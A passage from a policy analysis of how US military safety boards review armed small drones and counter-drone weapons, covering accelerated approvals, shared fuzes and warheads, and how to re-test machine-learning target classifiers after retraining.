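The interim approvals are harder to reconcile with MIL-STD-882E, which has no "manageable" level of risk. Its tables assign a High risk to a classifier with an index of 1 and unfinished analysis, so a reviewer who follows them has no basis for an interim approval. But a reviewer who refuses approval has to do the new paperwork. The department states that the memorandum authorises no "compromises to public or Service member safety". Public safety matters here because the order is largely about defending bases and infrastructure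 inside the United States, where the people under a misdirected interceptor would mostly be American civilians.

Hegseth also issued a corrected copy of the guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on 10 November that the changes concern lawyers. Hegseth removed references to a deputy general counsel for the department's new drone office and a statement that JIATF-401 is part of that office. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through JIATF-401's own legal adviser. He also deleted a line saying the deputy would help coordinate a "fielding review", and it isn't clear whether that review will still take place. Vincent reports no change to the terms on weapons safety.

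### What Project Agincourt changes for the boards

Hegseth created the drone office on 29 June 2026 through the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). Its director oversees drones in Groups 1 to 3, counter-drone systems, and software for autonomy and swarming, but not existing major programs. The director makes the milestone decisions on these weapons, determines when they are ready for mass production, and can halt the fielding of any of them. The office must also "review, revise, and establish safety certification standards" for its programs.

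Project Agincourt followed on 30 September. It is a one-year effort to prepare a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, and the drone office leads it, according to the National Law Review. The command is still a proposal. A Senate bill would create something similar with its own authority over operational testing, but the House has no matching provision. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November in which the project's leaders planned to discuss new legal authorities with Congress by the end of the year. They wrote that the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress doesn't act.

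None of these documents abolishes a safety board or exempts a weapon from review, but the new drone office's power over certification standards could still change the boards' work considerably. The office has a conflict of interest because it buys drones and can rewrite the standards for them, whereas the Navy board's members must stay independent of the weapons they review. The same power could also do some good, because the office could adopt the Navy's rigor tasks for AI for its own programs without waiting for the joint working group on 882E, which has met since 2021 without publishing any rules for machine learning.

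It is also unclear who would settle a dispute between a board and a program. That decision belongs to the acquisition official with authority to accept the risk. The director now makes the milestone decisions and might claim that authority too, but the June memorandum does not mention accepting risk. If the new command eventually buys its own weapons, someone will also have to decide which board reviews them, since all three boards belong to military departments.

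The project's way of choosing weapons could weaken the evidence that reaches the boards. Hegseth wants to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Marine Corps Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The project's leaders wrote in an October letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, that competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which systems grow. Combat is a good test of whether a drone flies under jamming but a poor test of whether it picks the right vehicle. A burning farm truck looks much like a burning army truck on video, so somebody has to examine the wreck to tell them apart.

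### Approving the warhead and fuze once

A review goes faster when the board is already familiar with most of the weapon. *Drone Dominance ‘R’ Us* (Barth, 2026) describes how the Army's Armaments Center is developing a common electronic safe-and-arm device, the HEX-ESAD, and a family of warheads that snap onto it and fit almost any drone. Both follow a design standard called Picatinny CLIK, which companies can use for their own products. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that a consortium of more than 1,200 organisations is also looking for standard fuzes for drones.

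A service with 12 kinds of drone and five warheads would need 60 reviews if reviewers treated every pairing as a new weapon, but 17 if they could approve each drone and each warhead once against a common connection.

The fuze must still meet MIL-STD-1316, which Ostar-Exel and Picinic list as mandatory. They also describe a new joint procedure, JOTP-057, for remotely controlled fuzes on armed drones, including drones that return without firing. Small drones need such guidance because the usual arming conditions suit a shell or rocket that accelerates sharply at launch and does not return, whereas a quadcopter takes off gently and may return with a live warhead.

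Shared parts can create new hazards. The HEX-ESAD detects which warhead the crew has attached and adjusts its safety and firing settings to match. If it misidentified a large warhead as a small one, it might arm too close to the crew, so reviewers need to check that it correctly identifies every warhead in the family.

BriefGlance's *XTEND Secures U.S. Army Safety Board Approval for FPV Drone Systems* summarises XTEND's claim that the Army's fuze board cleared its arming system for a "limited operational assessment". The system is for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using a camera in the nose. XTEND says it is the first company in the United States to reach this stage.

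An approved fuze and warhead make the munition safer for its crew but don't affect which vehicle it attacks. The savings from common parts also don't extend to a classifier, because its error rate depends on the camera, which usually comes with the drone. One classifier used on 12 drone models needs 12 sets of tests, and more if soldiers can swap sensors as easily as warheads. *Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes* (Barth, 2026) reports that modern fuzes include artificial intelligence features for detecting targets, and that the board reviews modifications "which affect fuze safety". The board might never review a change to target detection that doesn't affect arming. If the Pentagon adopted CSIS's proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon in its own right, a board would have to examine the classifier even when every physical part was already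 approved.

### Releasing the weapon to one unit or one range

Reviewers can also approve a weapon for a few people in one place before they know enough to approve it for everyone. The U.S. Army does this with safety releases. According to its *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*, units receive them when soldiers try out equipment the Army has not formally adopted, as they did in recent exercises in Germany and Hawaii.

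A Marine exercise at Camp Lejeune on 3 July 2025, a week before Hegseth's order, was an example of a limited release. *Marines Conduct Live-Fire Test of Lethal Drone Munitions at Camp Lejeune* (Nygaard, 2025) reports that a general gave the infantry school two months to drop a live munition from a small drone. The munition, called Mjolnir, holds 500 grams of explosive and throws out ball bearings. The Navy's board had not fully reviewed it. Naval Air Systems Command examined the drone, the plan for controlling the range and the precautions, then issued an interim flight clearance.

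The day before the exercise, a Mjolnir landed 15 metres off target. During the exercise, one exploded on its way down instead of on impact. Nygaard mentions no injuries. The early explosion is a good argument for limited releases, because it happened over a range that the Marines controlled, and for finishing the review before troops carry the munition anywhere else. Major Jessica Del Castillo, who commands the small-drone school and planned the drop, said the Marines were only trying it out.

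A closed range is a weak test of a classifier. It has military targets but no civilians, so the classifier cannot make the most serious mistake there, which is identifying a civilian as a military target. Testers would have to bring in tractors, delivery vans and cars to check for this.

Limited releases suit a learned component better when the limits match the test data. If the munition was tested in the desert between April and October, a board could release it for use there in those months, to a battalion whose crews have practised rejecting targets that the software marks wrongly. That is more useful than a release limited only to "the 2nd Battalion", which could take its drones to Norway, outside the tested conditions.

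War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by a former official whose office rewrote Directive 3000.09, calls it a myth that the directive regulates experiments and prototypes. On that reading, a prototype that chooses its own targets could fly on a range without the directive's senior review. The safety staff who clear the trial would then be the main outside check on it, and they need to know that the software contains machine learning.

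### Controlling hazards by procedure

When there is no time to redesign a weapon, a service can write rules for the people who use it. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Approved Training Requirements for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2025) sets such rules for attack drones bought outside the normal programs. Only certified payload specialists may arm them, after a 40-hour course on handling explosives and preparing factory-made warheads. Pilots need at least 20 hours on a simulator, an 80-hour basic course and a 120-hour attack course. The people who train payload instructors must be combat engineers or bomb disposal technicians. The Corps issues range safety rules in memorandums, which it can revise quickly.

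These are sensible precautions against a warhead going off in someone's hands. But MIL-STD-882E ranks procedures and training as the least preferred precautions, after design changes, safety devices and warnings, because tired people skip steps. The Air Force's board likewise doesn't count procedures as making a hazard less likely unless its chair agrees.

A procedure also has to tell people what to do, which is hard with a classifier because nobody knows which of its answers to distrust. The Marine course descriptions cover flying, tactics and explosives. They mention drones with "varying levels of autonomy" but not errors in target recognition. A useful rule for the munition would be specific, such as forbidding crews to attack based only on the classifier's marking of a target when there is snow on the ground.

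Accident reporting also works less well for a classifier. The Marine Corps requires units to report any incident that causes injury, death, property damage or the "unintentional loss" of a drone. Suppose that in training the munition dives on a dummy tractor instead of the dummy tank the crew meant it to hit. Nobody is hurt, and the loss of the drone was intentional, so the unit arguably has nothing to report, even though this is the warning a safety board would most want to hear about. A service could fix this by requiring crews to report every attack on an unintended object, dummy or real.

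### Evidence on speed and accidents

Published goals far outnumber published results. The clearest measured case is Skyhammer, a counter-drone system. *ATEC accelerates safety confirmation for Skyhammer c-UAS* (Harris, 2026) reports that the Army took five days to produce a safety confirmation for it before a demonstration in April 2026.

| Step | Earlier time | Shortened time | Public sign of results |
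|---|---|---|---|
| Board's answer on arming a small drone | 45 days for a simple joint case handled by letter | 30 days | The Air Force board has a 30-day route |
| Legal review of a counter-drone weapon | No published figure | About 10 days | None found |
| Permission to connect a tested counter-drone system to military networks | Months | Days or weeks | None found |
| Army safety confirmation for Skyhammer | No published figure | 5 days | Completed |

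The earlier and later times in the top row aren't strictly comparable, because one covers simple cases of any kind and the other covers every request to arm a small drone. No board appears to have published how many such requests it has received, how many it approved, or how long its reviews took before and after July 2025. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the deadline has shortened reviews or only led boards to ask for more information sooner.

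The number of weapons has grown. Defense News' *Marine Corps fields 3,500 first-person view attack drones* quotes a colonel who said the Corps had gone from none to more than 3,500 since October. The U.S. Army's *Small drone live-fire sorties accelerate Army drone dominance* quotes an Army engineer who was more cautious. After an August 2025 event at which small drones flew 17 sorties with lethal payloads, he said the Army was in the "very early stages" of arming drones of this size.

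The early explosion at Camp Lejeune is the only malfunction found in published accounts of American trials of armed small drones, and there seems to be no public count of injuries. The lack of other reported malfunctions is weak evidence of safety, because even if all 17 Army sorties went perfectly, the accident rate could still be as high as about 16 percent per sortie.

### The case for speed and the reply

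Hegseth argues that delay also harms people. He wrote in July 2025 that drones had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine, that adversaries build millions of them a year, and that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". A soldier without a drone may have to cross open ground to find out what is behind a wall. Supporters can add that a slow review board doesn't always prevent a weapon's use, because troops under fire will tape a grenade to a hobby drone, which gives them a weapon with no safe-and-arm function.

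Some of the delay also has nothing to do with safety. A weapon gets no safer while its finished package waits four months for the Air Force board's next meeting. The services can cut that kind of waiting without causing more deaths.

The drone's low price is a weaker argument for releasing it quickly. Hegseth wrote that small drones resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes, and *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* (Klare, 2025) treats that comparison as the basis for buying them like ammunition. The comparison is a fair reason to relax airworthiness rules, since a crew can afford to crash an unarmed five-pound drone in a field. But weapon safety boards exist to review munitions, and under 882E a death is Catastrophic whatever the weapon costs. Small drones can carry lethal charges. At Camp Lejeune, a Marine used a drone the size of a small backpack to detonate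 a charge with hundreds of steel ball bearings four or five metres from a target.

Cheapness can even increase the danger, because services launch cheap drones in larger numbers. If a fault hurts one person in every 1,000 launches, a service that launches 50 expensive missiles a year may never see it, but one that launches 3,500 drones should expect three or four injuries. Redington, the Army fuze engineer, writes that most fuze safety requirements have been "paid for with the lives of soldiers and civilians".

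Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how the weapon would be used in the meantime. Suppose a board wants eight weeks to test the munition's classifier over snow, and a unit at war would make 20 attacks a week with it, or 160 in total. If one attack in 20 hit a civilian vehicle and killed two people, releasing the munition now would kill 16 civilians. If the munition would save three soldiers a week, 24 more soldiers would die during the delay. Releasing it now would then be better for someone willing to count soldiers and civilians together, though many commanders and lawyers would not be. If it would save only one soldier a week, the delay would be better by the same count. The delay would cause no deaths in a unit training at home, but its crews would lose practice.

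The board won't know the figure of one in 20 until somebody has done the test, so it would be weighing a harm it can see against a guess. A partial release could avoid that choice. The munition's operator selects targets from video, which works without the classifier's marks. The board could approve the fuze, warhead and flight code within 30 days, let crews fly over snow with the marks switched off, and allow the marks only in the places and seasons that testers have covered. Crews would search more slowly without the marks, but they wouldn't have to wait for more testing to get the weapon.

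## Reviewing the weapon again after the model is retrained

A board approves one configuration of a weapon, meaning a particular set of parts, drawings and software versions. If the Army releases the loitering munition for use in the desert, and the developers then add pictures taken in snow and continue training the classifier, almost every weight changes but no line of code does. A comparison of the source code would therefore show no difference, although the new classifier may label many vehicles differently.

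### How safety engineers sort ordinary changes

When programmers change ordinary software, a safety engineer traces the changed lines to the functions that use them, and those functions to the hazard list. MIL-STD-882E has an optional task, Task 304, for checking proposed engineering changes for new hazards.

| Change to the munition | What tracing shows | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| New battery icon | Only the display uses it | Test the display and record the new version |
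| Longer wait before the drone treats its radio link as lost | It delays the automatic pull-out from a dive | Repeat the analysis and tests for that function, and tell the board |
| New compiler, the program that turns source code into processor instructions | It affects every function | Rerun all the tests |

Changing the compiler is the closest match to retraining, because it can alter nearly every byte of the installed program while the source code stays the same. But engineers can still read the source code to see what the program should do, and they have nothing comparable for a network.

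Tracing the effects of a change to a network doesn't show whether it needs a full review, because every weight can affect every score. Any change to the weights can therefore affect every function that uses the network's label. A strict reviewer could demand a full review after each retraining, which would delay corrections to known faults. A program office could argue that no review is needed because the code hasn't changed.

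The program can at least record exactly what it changed. The record should cover the weights file and its checksum, the training pictures and labels, the training settings, the code that prepares each picture, and the score a vehicle needs before the classifier marks it. The required score is easy to overlook, but lowering it from 0.95 to 0.80 will make the drone mark more civilian vehicles even though the weights are the same. The launch equipment should also log the version before each flight, because the munition destroys its own copy when it explodes.

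### Nightly retraining

In a July 2025 order, the Department of Defense called for a "continuous-adaptation model" for small drones. New data would arrive each day for "nightly model retraining", and troops could install new software within hours. Each update would need only an automated cybersecurity validation and an expedited authorization from the command. The order doesn't mention a weapon safety check at that step. A board has 30 days to answer a request to arm a small drone, and a developer who retrained the model every night would produce 30 new versions in that time.

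The order doesn't require troops to install every version, so a developer could retrain the model nightly and release a new version monthly. The difference between retraining and release matters because a cybersecurity check normally confirms that a file came from the right source and that nobody has altered it, so a genuine file would pass even if its network had started to confuse water tankers with military trucks.

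There are good reasons to update the model quickly. An enemy may repaint its vehicles, winter may arrive, or a crew may find that the classifier marks school buses as targets. If a corrected version waits months for review, crews keep using the faulty one.

The new data may be poor, though. Hegseth's order doesn't specify who will label it. If the developers treated every vehicle that an operator attacked as military, an attack on a farmer's truck would teach the network that such trucks are military. An enemy could also influence the next version by parking decoys where drones will film them. People who haven't seen the classifier's marks should do the labelling, which is hard to finish overnight.

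### What "material change" could mean

The ban on repeat safety reviews of counter-drone weapons doesn't apply if "a material change creates a new risk", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Neither that announcement nor the summary by ExecutiveGov defines "material change".

A board could argue that new weights make a new configuration, so the ban on repeat reviews doesn't apply, while a program could argue that the ban holds until somebody shows a new risk. The program's reading is a problem because a board usually needs test results to find a new risk, and asking for them may count as repeating the review. Boards also have a reason to let updates through. Vincent reports that officials must record any delay or denial of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction".

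A board could avoid much of this argument by adopting its own tests before the first update arrives:

| Test | How to check it | Example of a material change |
|---|---|---|
| New target classes | Compare the lists of labels | Adding "friendly", or splitting "military" into tanks and trucks |
| New operating area | Compare the places and seasons in the test data with those in the release | Desert to snow |
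| Fixed safety test set | Run the old and new versions on pictures the developers have never seen | More errors, or a higher loss, on any one type of vehicle |
| Changed sensor | Compare camera parts, settings and software | A new lens that makes distant vehicles look larger |

Three of these tests need only records, so a reviewer could finish them in an hour. A change that failed any of them would go back to the board, however accurate the retrained model was.

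Testers have to use the fixed test set to find the remaining changes, where the labels, area and camera are the same but the network behaves differently. The loss, which measures how far the scores are from the right answer, can give an earlier warning than a count of errors. If the score for "civilian" on a picture of a tanker falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the network still labels it correctly, but the loss rises from about 0.1 to 0.5. Like average accuracy, average loss can hide a problem, so testers should calculate the loss for each type of vehicle.

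### An update that improves the average

Suppose the test set has 10,000 pictures of different vehicles, half of them military. The munition's classifier gets 94 percent right and an updated version gets 96 percent right, so the number of errors falls from 600 to 400.

Only 100 of the pictures show water tankers. The old version labelled five of them military and the new one labels ten, so the error rate on tankers has doubled from 5 to 10 percent. This increase is hard to notice because the new version makes 200 fewer mistakes overall. The tanker errors could easily increase like this if the new training pictures came from a front line with many army trucks and no tankers. Networks can lose old skills when developers train them only on new material, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

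Even testers who count the tankers separately may miss the change. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of exactly *k* errors on *n* different tankers is

C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tankers out of *n*. Suppose earlier tests have established the old rate of 5 percent well. The testers can then set an alarm at a number of errors that a version with that rate would reach less than one time in 20.

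| Different tankers tested | Errors that raise the alarm | Chance of noticing that the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 or more | 13% |
| 50 | 6 or more | 38% |
| 100 | 10 or more | 55% |
| 200 | 16 or more | 86% |

With 100 tankers, the testers have only slightly better than an even chance of noticing the increase. They need about 200 to be fairly sure of noticing it. If the old rate was 1 percent and doubled to 2 percent, they would need about 900 for a roughly four in five chance.

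If one vehicle in 100 on the road is a tanker, a team that films 60 vehicles a day would need about 11 months to record 200 tankers. Searching for tankers would be faster, but the team still couldn't record 200 new ones every night. It can reuse the same 200 pictures for later updates, provided the developers never see them.

Frequent retraining makes the alarm less reliable. A version whose error rates have not changed would still have about a 59 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm if it were tested on 200 pictures of each of 20 types of vehicle and the results were independent. A bad version may also pass by chance. If a developer submitted ten versions, each with double the old error rate on tankers, and their results were independent, there would be about a 79 percent chance that at least one passed. The board should therefore limit how many versions a developer can submit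 and regularly replace some of the pictures.

Testers can also list every picture that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. If most of the tankers on that list were filmed from behind, the developers know what to fix, even when the numbers are too small to prove that the error rate has risen.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The Department of Defense wants weapons that developers can retrain quickly. Under Directive 3000.09, testers must confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". For weapons that need a senior review, officials must also verify before fielding that developers can correct unintended behaviour in time.

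After a weapon's initial operational test, any further change, however quickly it is made, must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that it hasn't degraded "critical safety features", a term the directive doesn't define. The department wants this testing to use automated tools whenever feasible. Testers must also look for new *operating states*, such as a new mode of flight, and may have to test each one separately. Retraining a classifier probably wouldn't create a new operating state, because the drone would still search, track and dive as before.

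The rule on changes also applies only after the initial operational test, and a cheap drone that a colonel buys directly might never go through that test. The general requirement for realistic testing still applies to it, but a unit could more easily treat an update as routine maintenance.

A weapon that has passed a senior review needs another if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" and fall outside what officials approved. It isn't clear whether new weights count as a changed algorithm. That may depend on how broadly the program first described its weapon, so officials who want to review later versions should insist on a narrow description.

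Without specific approval, commanders may not modify an exempt weapon, such as the munition, to operate outside the exemption. This could matter if troops can swap software packages in the field, since one package might let the drone choose its own targets. The services must also obtain legal reviews of modifications, and nobody has explained how lawyers would keep up if the software were modified every night.

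### What records the 2026 software instruction requires

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (Instruction 8430.01, 2026) took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires software teams to record the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software" and to include this record in the evidence that goes with the software.

The clause may not cover the munition's classifier, because it sits in a section on AI in software development, which mostly concerns programmers who use AI to write code. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes the section the same way. On that reading, a team would have to record which AI model helped write the flight code, but not which pictures trained the classifier. On a broader reading, the training pictures did "generate" the classifier, so the team would have to record them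 too. The department's stated aim of tracing "AI-driven components" supports the broader reading, and keeping the record takes very little work.

Another paragraph, which fits the classifier better, requires the services to set measurable benchmarks for each "AI-enabled capability", verify them before deployment, and monitor them continuously while the capability is in use. The department leaves the choice of benchmarks to others, so a program could choose average accuracy as its benchmark and approve the update that doubled the errors on tankers. Monitoring a weapon that destroys itself is also difficult unless the crew's equipment saves the video and somebody checks what the drone hit.

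A person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. A weapon program could argue that new weights are not an AI-generated change, since ordinary training software produced them. Even if the program accepted that the rule applies, the weights are just a file of numbers, so the approver would need the test results to make a useful decision.

The instruction does not cover software paid for from research and prototype budgets until it moves into acquisition or operational use, so a developer might train the first versions of a classifier without keeping any of these records. Years later, nobody may be able to find out where the pictures came from. A program office should therefore require the records in its first research contract.

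### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical regulators have faced the same problem with software that reads scans. Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. In its December 2024 guidance, the agency asked manufacturers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will make and test them, and assess the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but other changes may need one.

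A plan for the munition might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Changes allowed | New weights from new pictures of the approved area and season, with the same labels, camera, code and marking threshold |
| Test | An outside team runs 200 hidden pictures of each vehicle type |
| Pass mark | Fewer than 16 errors on tankers, with a similar limit for every other type |
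| Attempts | One version a month |
| Release | A named officer approves it and sends the results to the board |
| If it fails | Crews keep the version they have |

The pass mark should stay tied to the version the board approved. If the plan let each update be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could raise the error rate on tankers from 5 to 15 percent without breaking a rule.

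Crews also need to be able to return to an earlier version, and the service shouldn't rely on the supplier for this. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the June 2026 presidential memorandum bars companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed. A supplier that discovered a fault might only be able to warn the service, which would then have to find every drone with that version.

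Weapons are a harder case than medical scanners because a hospital often learns later whether a patient had the disease, while an army may never learn who was in a truck. Enemies can also study the software and change their appearance to fool it. A weapon board would therefore have reason to allow a narrower range of changes than a medical regulator, and to let the plan expire after a few months.

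There is no public account of a US weapon board using such a plan for a learned component, and boards publish very little about what they approve. The nearest published equivalent is the rule in Directive 3000.09 that lets a modified weapon keep its senior approval if it stays within the original scope. The X-62A is a practical precedent because its fixed safety limits allowed quick changes to its AI. The munition's boundary code could support quick updates in the same way because retraining doesn't change it. For vehicles inside the area, the board would still need the test on tankers.
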